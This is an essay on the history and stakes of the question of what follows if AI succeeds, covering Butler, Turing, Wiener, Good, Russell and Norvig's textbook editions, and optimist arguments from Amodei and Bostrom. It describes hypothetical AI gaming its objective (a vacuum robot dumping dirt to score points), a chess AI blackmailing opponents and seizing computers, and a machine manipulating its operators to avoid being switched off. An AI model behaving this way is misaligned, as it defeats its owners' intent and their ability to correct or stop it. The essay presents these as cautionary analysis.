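# What Success in AI Would Mean for Humanity, and Whether It Could Go Wrong

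## The question and who first asked it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do the mental work people do. For most of its history, researchers wrote a great deal about how to reach that goal and very little about what would follow. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has been asking "What if we succeed?" for longer than most. In *Human Compatible*, he traces the question to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, where a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question dismays the critics, who have thought much more about beating one another than about being right. Russell saw that he could ask the leaders of AI much the same thing, and his 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig ends with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?"

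"Success" in that question can mean building machines that match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, or it can mean that AI makes the world better. It is best to use the word for the technical achievement, since that leaves open whether the outcome is good. In this sense, breeders who set out to produce a hardier rabbit have succeeded once the rabbit exists, even if it then damages the surrounding farms.

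Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task that people, alone or in groups, can do well. One such system could design a bridge and, given a suitable robot body, cook dinner for a hundred guests. "Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mean nearly the same thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden and colleagues, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). A superintelligence would outperform chemists and generals in their own fields, as chess programs already outperform grandmasters at chess.

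An objective is what people build or train a machine to bring about, often written as a number for the machine to maximize, such as its score in a video game. Misalignment is a gap between what a machine pursues and what the people affected want. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a self-driving car whose only objective is safety. Every road carries some risk from other drivers, so the car can meet this objective perfectly only by staying in the garage. It would do so without any malfunction, because its objective leaves out the passenger's wish to get somewhere.

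### The goal of the field

AI researchers aimed at general ability from the start. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the summer of 1956, which is usually considered the start of the field. They based the proposal on the conjecture, quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts and solve problems "now reserved for humans", a phrase the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes from the proposal. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems in a summer.

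Machines of that kind might leave little need for people in most white-collar jobs. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both stressed this, as *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* points out, but the founders of AI did not. They did know of the worry, though. Shannon had written that the chapters on machines in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* were "disturbingly prophetic" on rereading.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other pioneers, went further in 1957. They announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems these could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon also predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years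 after Simon's date. In 1977 McCarthy told an interviewer that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take between five and 500 years. Forecasts like these probably made it easy to leave the consequences for others to think about.

Russell gives a reason to doubt that anyone could recognise when machines are about to match human intelligence, which is also a reason not to put the question off until then. A machine can be excellent at one mental task and incapable of another, to a degree seldom seen in people. Search engines remember very well but cannot plan, and chess programs have the opposite strengths. No single scale of intelligence fits both, so there will be no one day on which AI exceeds human intelligence. Russell argues that by the time a system is competent across the board, it will almost certainly be far ahead of people in many areas,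 because computers have such advantages in speed, memory and the amount they can read. If that is right, some of the effects of success will arrive before anyone agrees that it has happened.

### The first answers

Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, gave an answer long before electronic computers existed, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". He observed that machinery had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* faster than any line of animals or plants could, and he thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. People were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would become for machines what intellect is for us. If this continued, he argued, humans would become the inferior race, standing to machines as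 "the horse and the dog" stand to man.

Butler expected machines to treat people about as well as a sensible farmer treats livestock, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that people had an interest in helping them do so. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If people found they could not, he argued, that would prove their servitude had already begun.

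It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant the letter, which is partly a joke and relies mostly on the analogy with species. He also didn't explain what a machine would try to do once it was dominant. His account of how people might lose their position holds up better. In the letter, machines take over without conquest, because people hand over one task after another for convenience and eventually can't manage without them.

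Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took up Butler's theme in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He presented it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He expected machines to learn mostly from experience, somewhat as a child does, so their makers' knowledge would not obviously limit how intelligent they could become. Once the method had started to work, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for what that would look like. In another, milder remark from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he said that people might keep the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even so "we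 should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

Turing predicted that more capable machines would take control, but his prediction doesn't explain why greater ability would lead them to do so. Russell answers that Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives that conflict with human benefit. Russell may be right, but the sentences he quotes from Turing are about ability and don't mention objectives.

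Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed that May. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

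Wiener thought that a machine could be dangerous without being smarter than its owners if it was faster than they were. People might understand what it was doing only after it had finished. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but give no feedback about where the limbs are, so the patient falls. An off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

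Speed does harm here because the instruction was wrong, and Wiener's other examples are also about wrong instructions. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might pursue a win on points even if that destroyed the country. He found the same pattern in old stories about magic, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He thought that making the machine more intelligent would not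 help, because it could not be both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

Wiener's warning differs from Turing's and depends on weaker assumptions. His factory owner is ruined even though Wiener believed that the brain would remain better at some level of thought for a long time.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his main argument, that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Samuel argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion too.

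This is a good reply to Butler's idea of a rival race with a destiny of its own, but a much weaker one to the bottle factory example. That machine has no will either, and it bankrupts its owner by carrying out the owner's intention exactly as specified. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also a likely source of trouble, because a person can write every rule and still not foresee what follows from them. Samuel's own program had found ways to beat him. Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about machines than about how well people know what they have asked for. Russell and Norvig adopt Wiener's warning about purposes and agree with Samuel that humans design these systems, so a machine "taking control" would be a failure of design.

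Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He granted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information, and that this would have alarmed Wiener even more. Two decades without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for Samuel's view, because the computers of 1981 could do so little outside the narrow jobs people gave them.

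I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, added an argument about what happens after success. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The central argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
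2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
4. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

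The first two steps show that the machine could improve on its designers' work, but not how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, so "unquestionably" is too strong. The condition in the fourth step deserves at least as much attention as the explosion, but people often leave it out when they quote the passage. Barrat complains about this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the sentence without the condition. Good's optimism depends on it. The condition is also circular, because people would be asking the machine how to control it, and they could trust the answer only if the machine were already docile.

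Good kept returning to the problem, and Muehlhauser (2012) collects several of his attempts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good wrote that the result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why being able to switch a machine off might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid and too old to worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. By 1998, according to a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening line of his paper should now read "extinction", because he thought competition between countries would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

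### Where AI stands in December 2026

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and nobody did. He also guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading systems of 2026 do run on neural networks. Those systems now do things that the founders only promised. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred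 Sumner (July 2026) described moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The abilities are still as uneven as Russell said they would be. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) had general-purpose models steer a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two strong models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain. Even so, AI already does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, and governments and companies now have to plan around "if we succeed". Success could go wrong because machines pursue objectives that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them (loss of control), because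 people turn obedient machines against one another, or because institutions come to depend on AI until most people have little influence left (gradual disempowerment). The worst end to any of these would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

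## How textbooks treated success

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the closest thing the field has to a standard textbook. According to the biographical note in Russell's *Human Compatible*, over 1,300 universities in 118 countries teach from it. In each of its four editions, published over 25 years, Russell and Norvig considered what would follow if AI succeeded. They moved the discussion to different parts of the book and gave a different answer in each edition.

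| Edition | Where the question sits | Space | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1995 | The closing section, "What If We Do Succeed?" | One section | Good and bad outcomes are both possible |
| Second, 2003 | Section 26.3, after a discussion of whether machines can think | The last of six listed risks | Researchers should redirect their work if harm is likelier than benefit |
| Third, 2010 | Section 26.3, with short mentions in chapter 1 and a closing section | About 3.5 pages on human extinction and up to two at the close | Systems that learn and alter themselves need safeguards |
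| Fourth, 2020 | Chapter 1 | About three pages on risks and benefits, and an earlier passage on objectives | Stop giving machines fixed objectives |

### The first edition and the vacuum cleaner

In the 1995 textbook, the question came last, in a section of its own. By Russell's summary, the section points to possible good and bad outcomes and reaches no firm conclusion. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) remembered "a fairly balanced picture" of enormous benefits against mass unemployment and a problem of control. These are an author's recollections from two decades later, and someone who now worries a great deal about control may remember the worry as larger than it was, but both accounts describe a section that was neutral.

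Russell thought it obvious that building systems smarter than yourself raises an issue of control. He suggests that a gorilla might ask whether its ancestors should have produced humans. But he admits that at the time he had no good understanding of why people would fail to keep control of AI. The gorilla comparison does little to explain this, because gorillas never designed humans, whereas engineers do design AI systems and one might expect them to design systems that obey.

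Russell now thinks that his and Norvig's work on the first edition already contained the missing piece, as he explained in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview with the science site of Estonia's public broadcaster. They had worked out a general idea of an intelligent agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and then showed how all the earlier work in AI fitted it. Some researchers had built only part of an agent, while others had built a whole one for a restricted world, such as one that the agent can observe completely. Russell still thinks this was a useful way to organise the field, but he failed to notice that all these agents had to maximize some measure of performance, an assumption he now calls the standard model. A route-finder does well if its path is the shortest one to the destination. A game program does well if it wins, and a robot if it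 lifts the cup or fries the egg. He said this approach fails in the real world because nobody can fit everything that matters into one measure.

Russell pointed out in the interview that the first edition already contained examples of the problem. In one, an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner moves from square to square. If its owner scores it on the dirt it collects, it does best by dumping the dirt and collecting it again.

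A made-up example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose the floor has two squares, A and B, each with 5 grams of dirt. The robot starts on A and works for 100 steps. In each step it can suck up all the dirt on its square, move to the other square, empty its bag onto its square, or do nothing. The owner wants a clean floor and gives the robot one point for each gram it collects, which seems reasonable because vacuum cleaners are meant to collect dirt.

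A robot that cleans A, moves, and cleans B has 10 points after three steps. The floor is then clean, so it can earn nothing in the remaining 97 steps. A robot that looks further ahead will empty its 10 grams of dirt onto B and suck them up again, which takes two steps and earns 10 more points. It can do this 48 times and finish with 490 points.

Now suppose the owner gives one point for each square that is clean at the end of each step. The robot that cleans and stops gets one point for each of the first two steps and two points for each of the remaining 98, or 198 in all. The robot that dumps gets at most 150, because B is dirty about half the time.

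| | Points for dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor and stops | 10 | 198 |
| Dumps the dirt and collects it again | 490 | 150 |

If the original rule is kept but the robot loses 3 points each time it empties its bag, each round of dumping and collecting still earns 7 points, so the robot carries on. A penalty of more than 10 points would stop the dumping, but it would not stop a robot that can knock over a flowerpot from doing so and collecting the soil. Points for clean squares work much better, because they reward the state of the floor that the owner wants instead of an activity that usually leads to it. But they still leave things out. If visitors sometimes walk in with muddy shoes, the robot loses points each time, so it would score higher if it could keep the door shut.

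Nothing in this robot malfunctions, and only a fairly capable robot could go wrong in this way. One that couldn't empty its own bag, or couldn't work out that doing so would raise its score, would clean the floor under either rule. This largely explains why people might lose control of machines they had designed themselves, a question Russell couldn't answer in 1994. He and Norvig didn't make the connection, perhaps because a vacuum cleaner with a bad scoring rule is only a nuisance, since its owner can switch it off and write a better rule.

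### The second edition: a duty and a list

In the second edition, Russell and Norvig moved the discussion of risk into chapter 26, *Philosophical Foundations*. They began that chapter by asking whether AI is possible at all. They defined AI as the quest for the best agent program on a given machine, which makes success always possible in theory. A machine with *k* bits of storage can hold only 2^*k* programs, or 1,024 if *k* is 10, so in principle someone could test them all and keep the best. They admitted that for any realistic *k* there are far too many to test. Russell had developed a version of this idea, which he calls bounded optimality, to give the field a goal that was sure to have a solution.

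The definition doesn't specify what "best" means, so somebody has to choose how to score the programs. If the score is grams of dirt collected, an exhaustive test of every possible program will find that the best vacuum cleaner the hardware can support is the robot that dumps its dirt and collects it again. This definition of success in AI therefore includes the mistake that Russell later found in the first edition, and a more thorough search makes that mistake more certain.

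After 13 pages on whether machines could act intelligently or really think, Russell and Norvig asked whether people should build them. They wrote that if the effects of AI are more likely to be negative than positive, people in the field have a moral responsibility to redirect their research. They recalled that the internal combustion engine had brought air pollution, and that nuclear fission had brought Chernobyl and the threat of global destruction. They then listed six problems that AI seemed to raise but that building sound bridges, for example, does not. People might lose their jobs, their sense of being unique, or some of their privacy, and they might have too much or too little leisure. It might become unclear who is accountable for what AI systems do, and the success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

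The list seems odd now because it includes both human extinction and too much free time. Russell and Norvig were fairly relaxed about some of the items. They granted that AI programs had, in a sense, displaced thousands of workers who would otherwise be checking credit applications, but argued that those jobs would not exist without the programs.

The rule about redirecting research is weaker than it looks, at least if taken literally, because it compares how likely the harms and benefits are but not how large they are. Suppose AI had a 90% chance of making everyone rich and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Its effects would then be more likely positive than negative, so under the rule the research could go on. Ignoring size might be acceptable for most of the list, since people can recover from a bad labour market, but it makes the rule of little use for extinction. A more generous reader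 could take Russell and Norvig to mean the overall balance of good and bad, weighted by size. But the difficult part would then be deciding how much weight to give extinction, which the rule doesn't cover.

### The third edition: three ways to go wrong

In the third edition, Russell and Norvig kept the list but replaced the item on privacy with the risk that people would use AI for bad purposes. They also changed the balance of the section. According to *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, the end of the human race got three and a half pages, while the other five risks got one or two paragraphs each.

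In their textbook, Russell and Norvig asked whether an AI system is a bigger risk than ordinary software, and they looked at three possible sources of danger. One is that the system could misjudge what is happening. For example, a missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions of people. Ordinary software can fail in the same way.

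Another risk is a wrong objective. The textbook's example was a machine designed to minimize total human suffering over time. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the machine's best plan is to kill everyone as soon as possible. If 7 billion people each suffer one unit a year, every year of delay adds 7 billion units to the total, which stops growing once nobody is left. Killing everyone therefore gives the lowest total, unless the killing itself causes more suffering than it prevents. Like the dumping robot's score, this machine's score leaves out nearly everything its owners care about.

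Russell and Norvig considered the remaining source, learning, the most serious of the three and the only one unique to AI. A system that learns may gradually develop behaviour nobody intended. Here they quoted I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, including the condition that the machine be docile. One commenter on the LessWrong post had read the passage several times elsewhere without noticing the condition.

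Russell and Norvig then turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had proposed "friendly" AI. In their account, he held that designers should build in a wish not to harm people from the start, and should assume that their design has flaws and that the machine will change as it learns. Russell and Norvig thought that fixing a machine's values permanently would freeze the morals of its designers' time. A very powerful machine built that way in 1800 would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They also saw a problem with letting the values develop, because designers can't be sure what the values will become. The machine might observe that people see no harm in killing annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive, and conclude that it may kill people because their brains are primitive compared with its own.

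In 2010, Russell and Norvig had no solution to this dilemma. They concluded that even a program meant only for playing chess or proving theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. This is sensible, but an engineer would still not know what those safeguards are.

### The fourth edition: the problem moves to the front

Russell says that by 2013 he had become convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream of AI and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He and Norvig reflected this view in the next edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020, by raising the problem in chapter 1. They also made the case for it themselves, whereas before they had mainly reported it as something that Yudkowsky or others believed.

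Russell and Norvig's diagnosis had also changed. In 2010 they thought the worst danger was that a system would drift as it learned. In 2020 they focused on the objective itself, and they called the task of making the machine's objective agree with what people really prefer the "value alignment problem". They pointed out that for most of the field's history a wrong objective was easy to fix, because researchers worked in a laboratory or a simulation and could reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Researchers can't do that with a system that is already acting in the world, and Russell and Norvig added that the more intelligent the system is, the worse the consequences will be.

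Russell and Norvig's example is chess, which looks like the safest case because the rules of the game supply the objective. A machine that could reason and act beyond the board might try to hypnotize or blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking. It might also take over other computers to get more processing power. Russell and Norvig argue that this behavior would follow from making victory the only objective, and so would not be insane. A chess program that deals only with the board can do none of these things, which is probably why the standard model caused so little trouble for so long.

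Russell and Norvig also included the gorilla comparison in their textbook. Gorillas and humans had a common ancestor about seven million years ago, and gorillas now have essentially no control over their own future. If success in AI would do the same to people, they write, then perhaps people should stop work on AI and give up its benefits. This is much stronger than the duty they stated in 2003, which was only to redirect research if harm was more likely than benefit.

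Russell and Norvig don't think that outcome is inevitable, because people design these systems and can design them differently. They propose building machines that try to achieve human objectives while knowing that they don't know exactly what those objectives are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask permission, learn from what people do, and let people switch it off. The proposal also offers a way around the dilemma of 2010. The machine's aim of doing what people want can stay the same forever while its beliefs about what they want change, so nobody has to lock in the morals of 1800 or 2020. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that it is hard to infer what people want from what they do, because choices reflect preferences only through a very complicated mind. They add that people may not have consistent preferences in the first place, individually or as a group.

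In chapter 1 of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig say that the standard model is probably wrong in the long run, but most of the book teaches students to use it. They call it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all AI research has used the standard model, so almost all of their technical material does too. The table of contents of the global edition lists about four pages on unknown preferences and three on inferring objectives from behaviour, out of more than 1,070 pages before the appendices.

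The treatment of ethics near the end grew more, from about six pages in the third edition to 19, in a chapter that now has "Safety" in its title. The closing section on success no longer appears in the table of contents. The last chapter, "The Future of AI", has sections on components and architectures.

### Why so few courses covered it

An interviewer for the Estonian outlet ERR Novaator asked Russell whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into the book by, say, 2010. Russell replied, in effect, that the question could apply even to 1994. He said the omission was normal for computing. No lecturer mentioned ethics in any course during his doctorate, and he could not remember any computer science textbook from the time that had a chapter on it.

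He gave two reasons. Computer science was young, and people were busy trying to make something useful. They also probably thought their work stayed inside the digital world, where an image on a screen can't kill anyone or send anyone to prison. That stops being true once a court uses a program to help decide who stays in prison. Russell now thinks one has to look beyond a program's inputs and outputs to the larger system it becomes part of, including how people use it and whether they notice its mistakes.

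This is a fair account of computing in general, but it explains less about AI. In 1960, Wiener described learning machines in charge of missiles in one of the most widely read journals in science. Russell grew up on science fiction, had seen *2001*, and was familiar with the idea of machines getting out of control. By his own account, he was an optimist about technology and found the challenge of creating intelligence irresistible. The youth of the field also can't explain why, in 2017, he still found that his colleagues weren't asking what would happen if they succeeded. He considered whether the cause was inertia, and whether he was the one who was mistaken. But the arguments he heard for ignoring the issue had such simple flaws that he took them for a defensive reaction.

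David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, handles the future differently. The further reading in *Retrospect and Prospect*, the closing chapter of the second edition, includes a 2009 work by Mackworth on the "dangers and potentials" of AI and the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project. In *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 19.4*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) begin by warning that prediction is perilous. As evidence, they cite a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected its new computer to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy planned to finish the first of these thinking machines in about a year, for $100,000. Poole and Mackworth then make a modest forecast that AI for generating images, text, code and drugs will become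 more sophisticated.

The 1958 story is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for success, but it has no bearing on whether success would be good. Russell and Norvig's question starts with "if", so a teacher can discuss it without making a forecast.

By 2025 students could also learn from a textbook devoted to AI safety, written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It has room for much that Russell and Norvig leave out. But most of its readers already think the subject matters. Students who only want to build AI systems don't have to read it, though they may well be assigned chapter 1 of Russell and Norvig.

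### What page counts can show

The four editions can be read as a record of what AI researchers believed, with worry rising from one edition to the next, and some readers took them that way at the time. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* welcomed the third edition as mainstream coverage, and the first commenter called it the biggest boost to the legitimacy of friendly AI that they could think of.

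Russell's memory of 2010 doesn't support this. He writes that many people had by then begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers. The field's main scientific association had, however, held a panel on the subject in 2009. Much of the three and a half pages reports what such outsiders had argued. The pages are evidence that two textbook authors took the arguments seriously, but perhaps not that they agreed with them. Another commenter on the post noticed that Russell and Norvig had described Yudkowsky's challenge as one of checks and balances. The commenter didn't think this was Yudkowsky's view at all, and concluded that the two authors had either misunderstood him or were disagreeing with him without saying so.

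The fourth edition is no better a guide to what the field thought. Its change of emphasis follows Russell's change of mind in 2013, and in 2017 he was still puzzled by his colleagues' silence, so the book was, if anything, ahead of the field.

Little or no space in a textbook is also weak evidence of what its writers expected from AI. If hardly any computer science textbook had a chapter on ethics, then an AI textbook without one was typical, and we can infer very little from the omission. Space also depends on how much there is to teach. AI researchers clearly consider large language models important. Yet Russell told ERR Novaator that a fifth edition of his textbook with Norvig would not need a very big update to cover these models, which are the systems behind today's chatbots. In the 2020 edition, he and Norvig had already explained the underlying networks and how to train them on huge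 amounts of text, and had included sample output from GPT-2. They would add that the models have grown, and describe the newer training that makes models helpful and lets them reason before they answer. Russell said researchers understand this work in outline but have little detailed theory.

Russell would also keep the older chapters, even though the field now centers on language models. In the mid-1980s the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Some researchers kept studying neural networks, and without their work there would be no large language models today. An author who divides up the pages this way isn't going by what is currently popular in the field. By the same standard, the consequences of success could be the most important topic in the book and still take up only a third of one per cent of it, as human extinction did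 in 2010, because there were so few results to teach.

Russell and Norvig's priorities are probably easier to judge from where they put the question than from how many pages they gave it. A class that works through the book in order reaches chapter 26 in the last weeks of the course, if at all, but nearly everyone reads chapter 1.

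## The case that success would be a great good

When Russell and Norvig asked in 2020 whether people should stop work on AI, they noted that stopping would mean giving up its benefits. Optimists think these benefits are so large that giving them up, or even waiting too long for them, would be a disaster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most detailed account of them in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His company sells AI, and he admits that companies praising their own product can sound like propagandists. But he also writes a lot about the dangers, and the essay describes only what could happen if everything goes right. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, wrote in his essay *Reflections* that OpenAI now aims beyond human-level AI at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines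 on the future of AI*, 2025).

### Medicine and science

Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think even this could solve everything at once, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and thinking can't replace missing data. Particle physicists, for example, already have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. So for each field Amodei asks how much more people could achieve with far more intelligence available.

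Amodei thinks AI could speed up biology a great deal. He estimates that major discoveries, which come about once a year and are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, drive more than half of all progress in the field. A tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. Drug trials would still take time, but he points out that they go faster when a treatment clearly works, as with the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

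He expects this to bring prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and cures for most mental illness. He also expects people to live to 150. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers another doubling on trend. The lifespan forecast is his weakest. He grants that the earlier gain came mostly from saving children from disease, and that slowing old age is a different problem. Trials could also take decades unless researchers find early signs in the body that reliably show how fast someone is ageing.

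Amodei expected powerful AI to prove unsolved theorems, and this part of his forecast has already come true. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto treats this result as the best evidence of how far ahead the leading American companies are. The result supports Amodei's view of how capable AI would become. It is weaker evidence about medicine, because a proof needs no cell cultures or patients, so most of the limits he lists do not apply to mathematics.

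In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet in the same essay he asks companies to slow down because he fears safety work can't keep up.

### Material plenty

*If We Succeed* estimates the economic gains from AI without relying on new inventions. Russell asks what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable, which he sets, somewhat arbitrarily, at the 88th percentile in the United States. That would require world output to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

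The extra $674 trillion would arrive every year. To turn it into a single sum, Russell applies a discount rate of 5%, which means asking how much money, earning 5% interest, would pay out that amount forever:

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion

The sum falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Even the lowest figure is far larger than all the money people have invested in AI.

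The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed railways, electricity and computers. Russell thinks general-purpose AI could produce another by using existing technology better and on a larger scale. Big projects now need many specialists and layers of contractors, but AI systems could all share the same knowledge and skills and differ only physically, such as in whether they had legs, wheels or rotors.

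Russell's calculation holds output without AI fixed at $76 trillion, which is unrealistic but has a fairly small effect on the total. If output grew by 3% a year without AI, it would reach $750 trillion in about 76 years. Counting only the gap between output with and without AI until then lowers the total to about $11.7 quadrillion. The discount rate has a bigger effect, since a rate of 10% would cut Russell's figure in half.

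The sum doesn't account for how income is distributed. It would still come to $13.5 quadrillion if a few companies kept all the new income and nobody else's living standard rose. Russell acknowledges that he sets politics and economics aside, and he warns that corporations, elites or countries may hoard the technology. He also expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive. Robots could build many more houses, but they couldn't make more land in the middle of Paris, so a family with ten times the income might still be unable to live there.

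Amodei has a similar hope for poor countries. If their economies grew by 20% a year, sub-Saharan Africa, where output is about $2,000 per person, would reach China's current level within a decade. He calls this a dream scenario and is less confident about it than about medicine, because intelligence can't overcome corruption and weak institutions as readily as it can solve technical problems.

### The cost of delay

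About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom uses this number to argue for speed in building superintelligence. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics make.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which works out to about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

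(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit follows mostly from the assumption that people would live 35 times as long. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years are worth about 18 of today's years and the 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit drops to about 44%.

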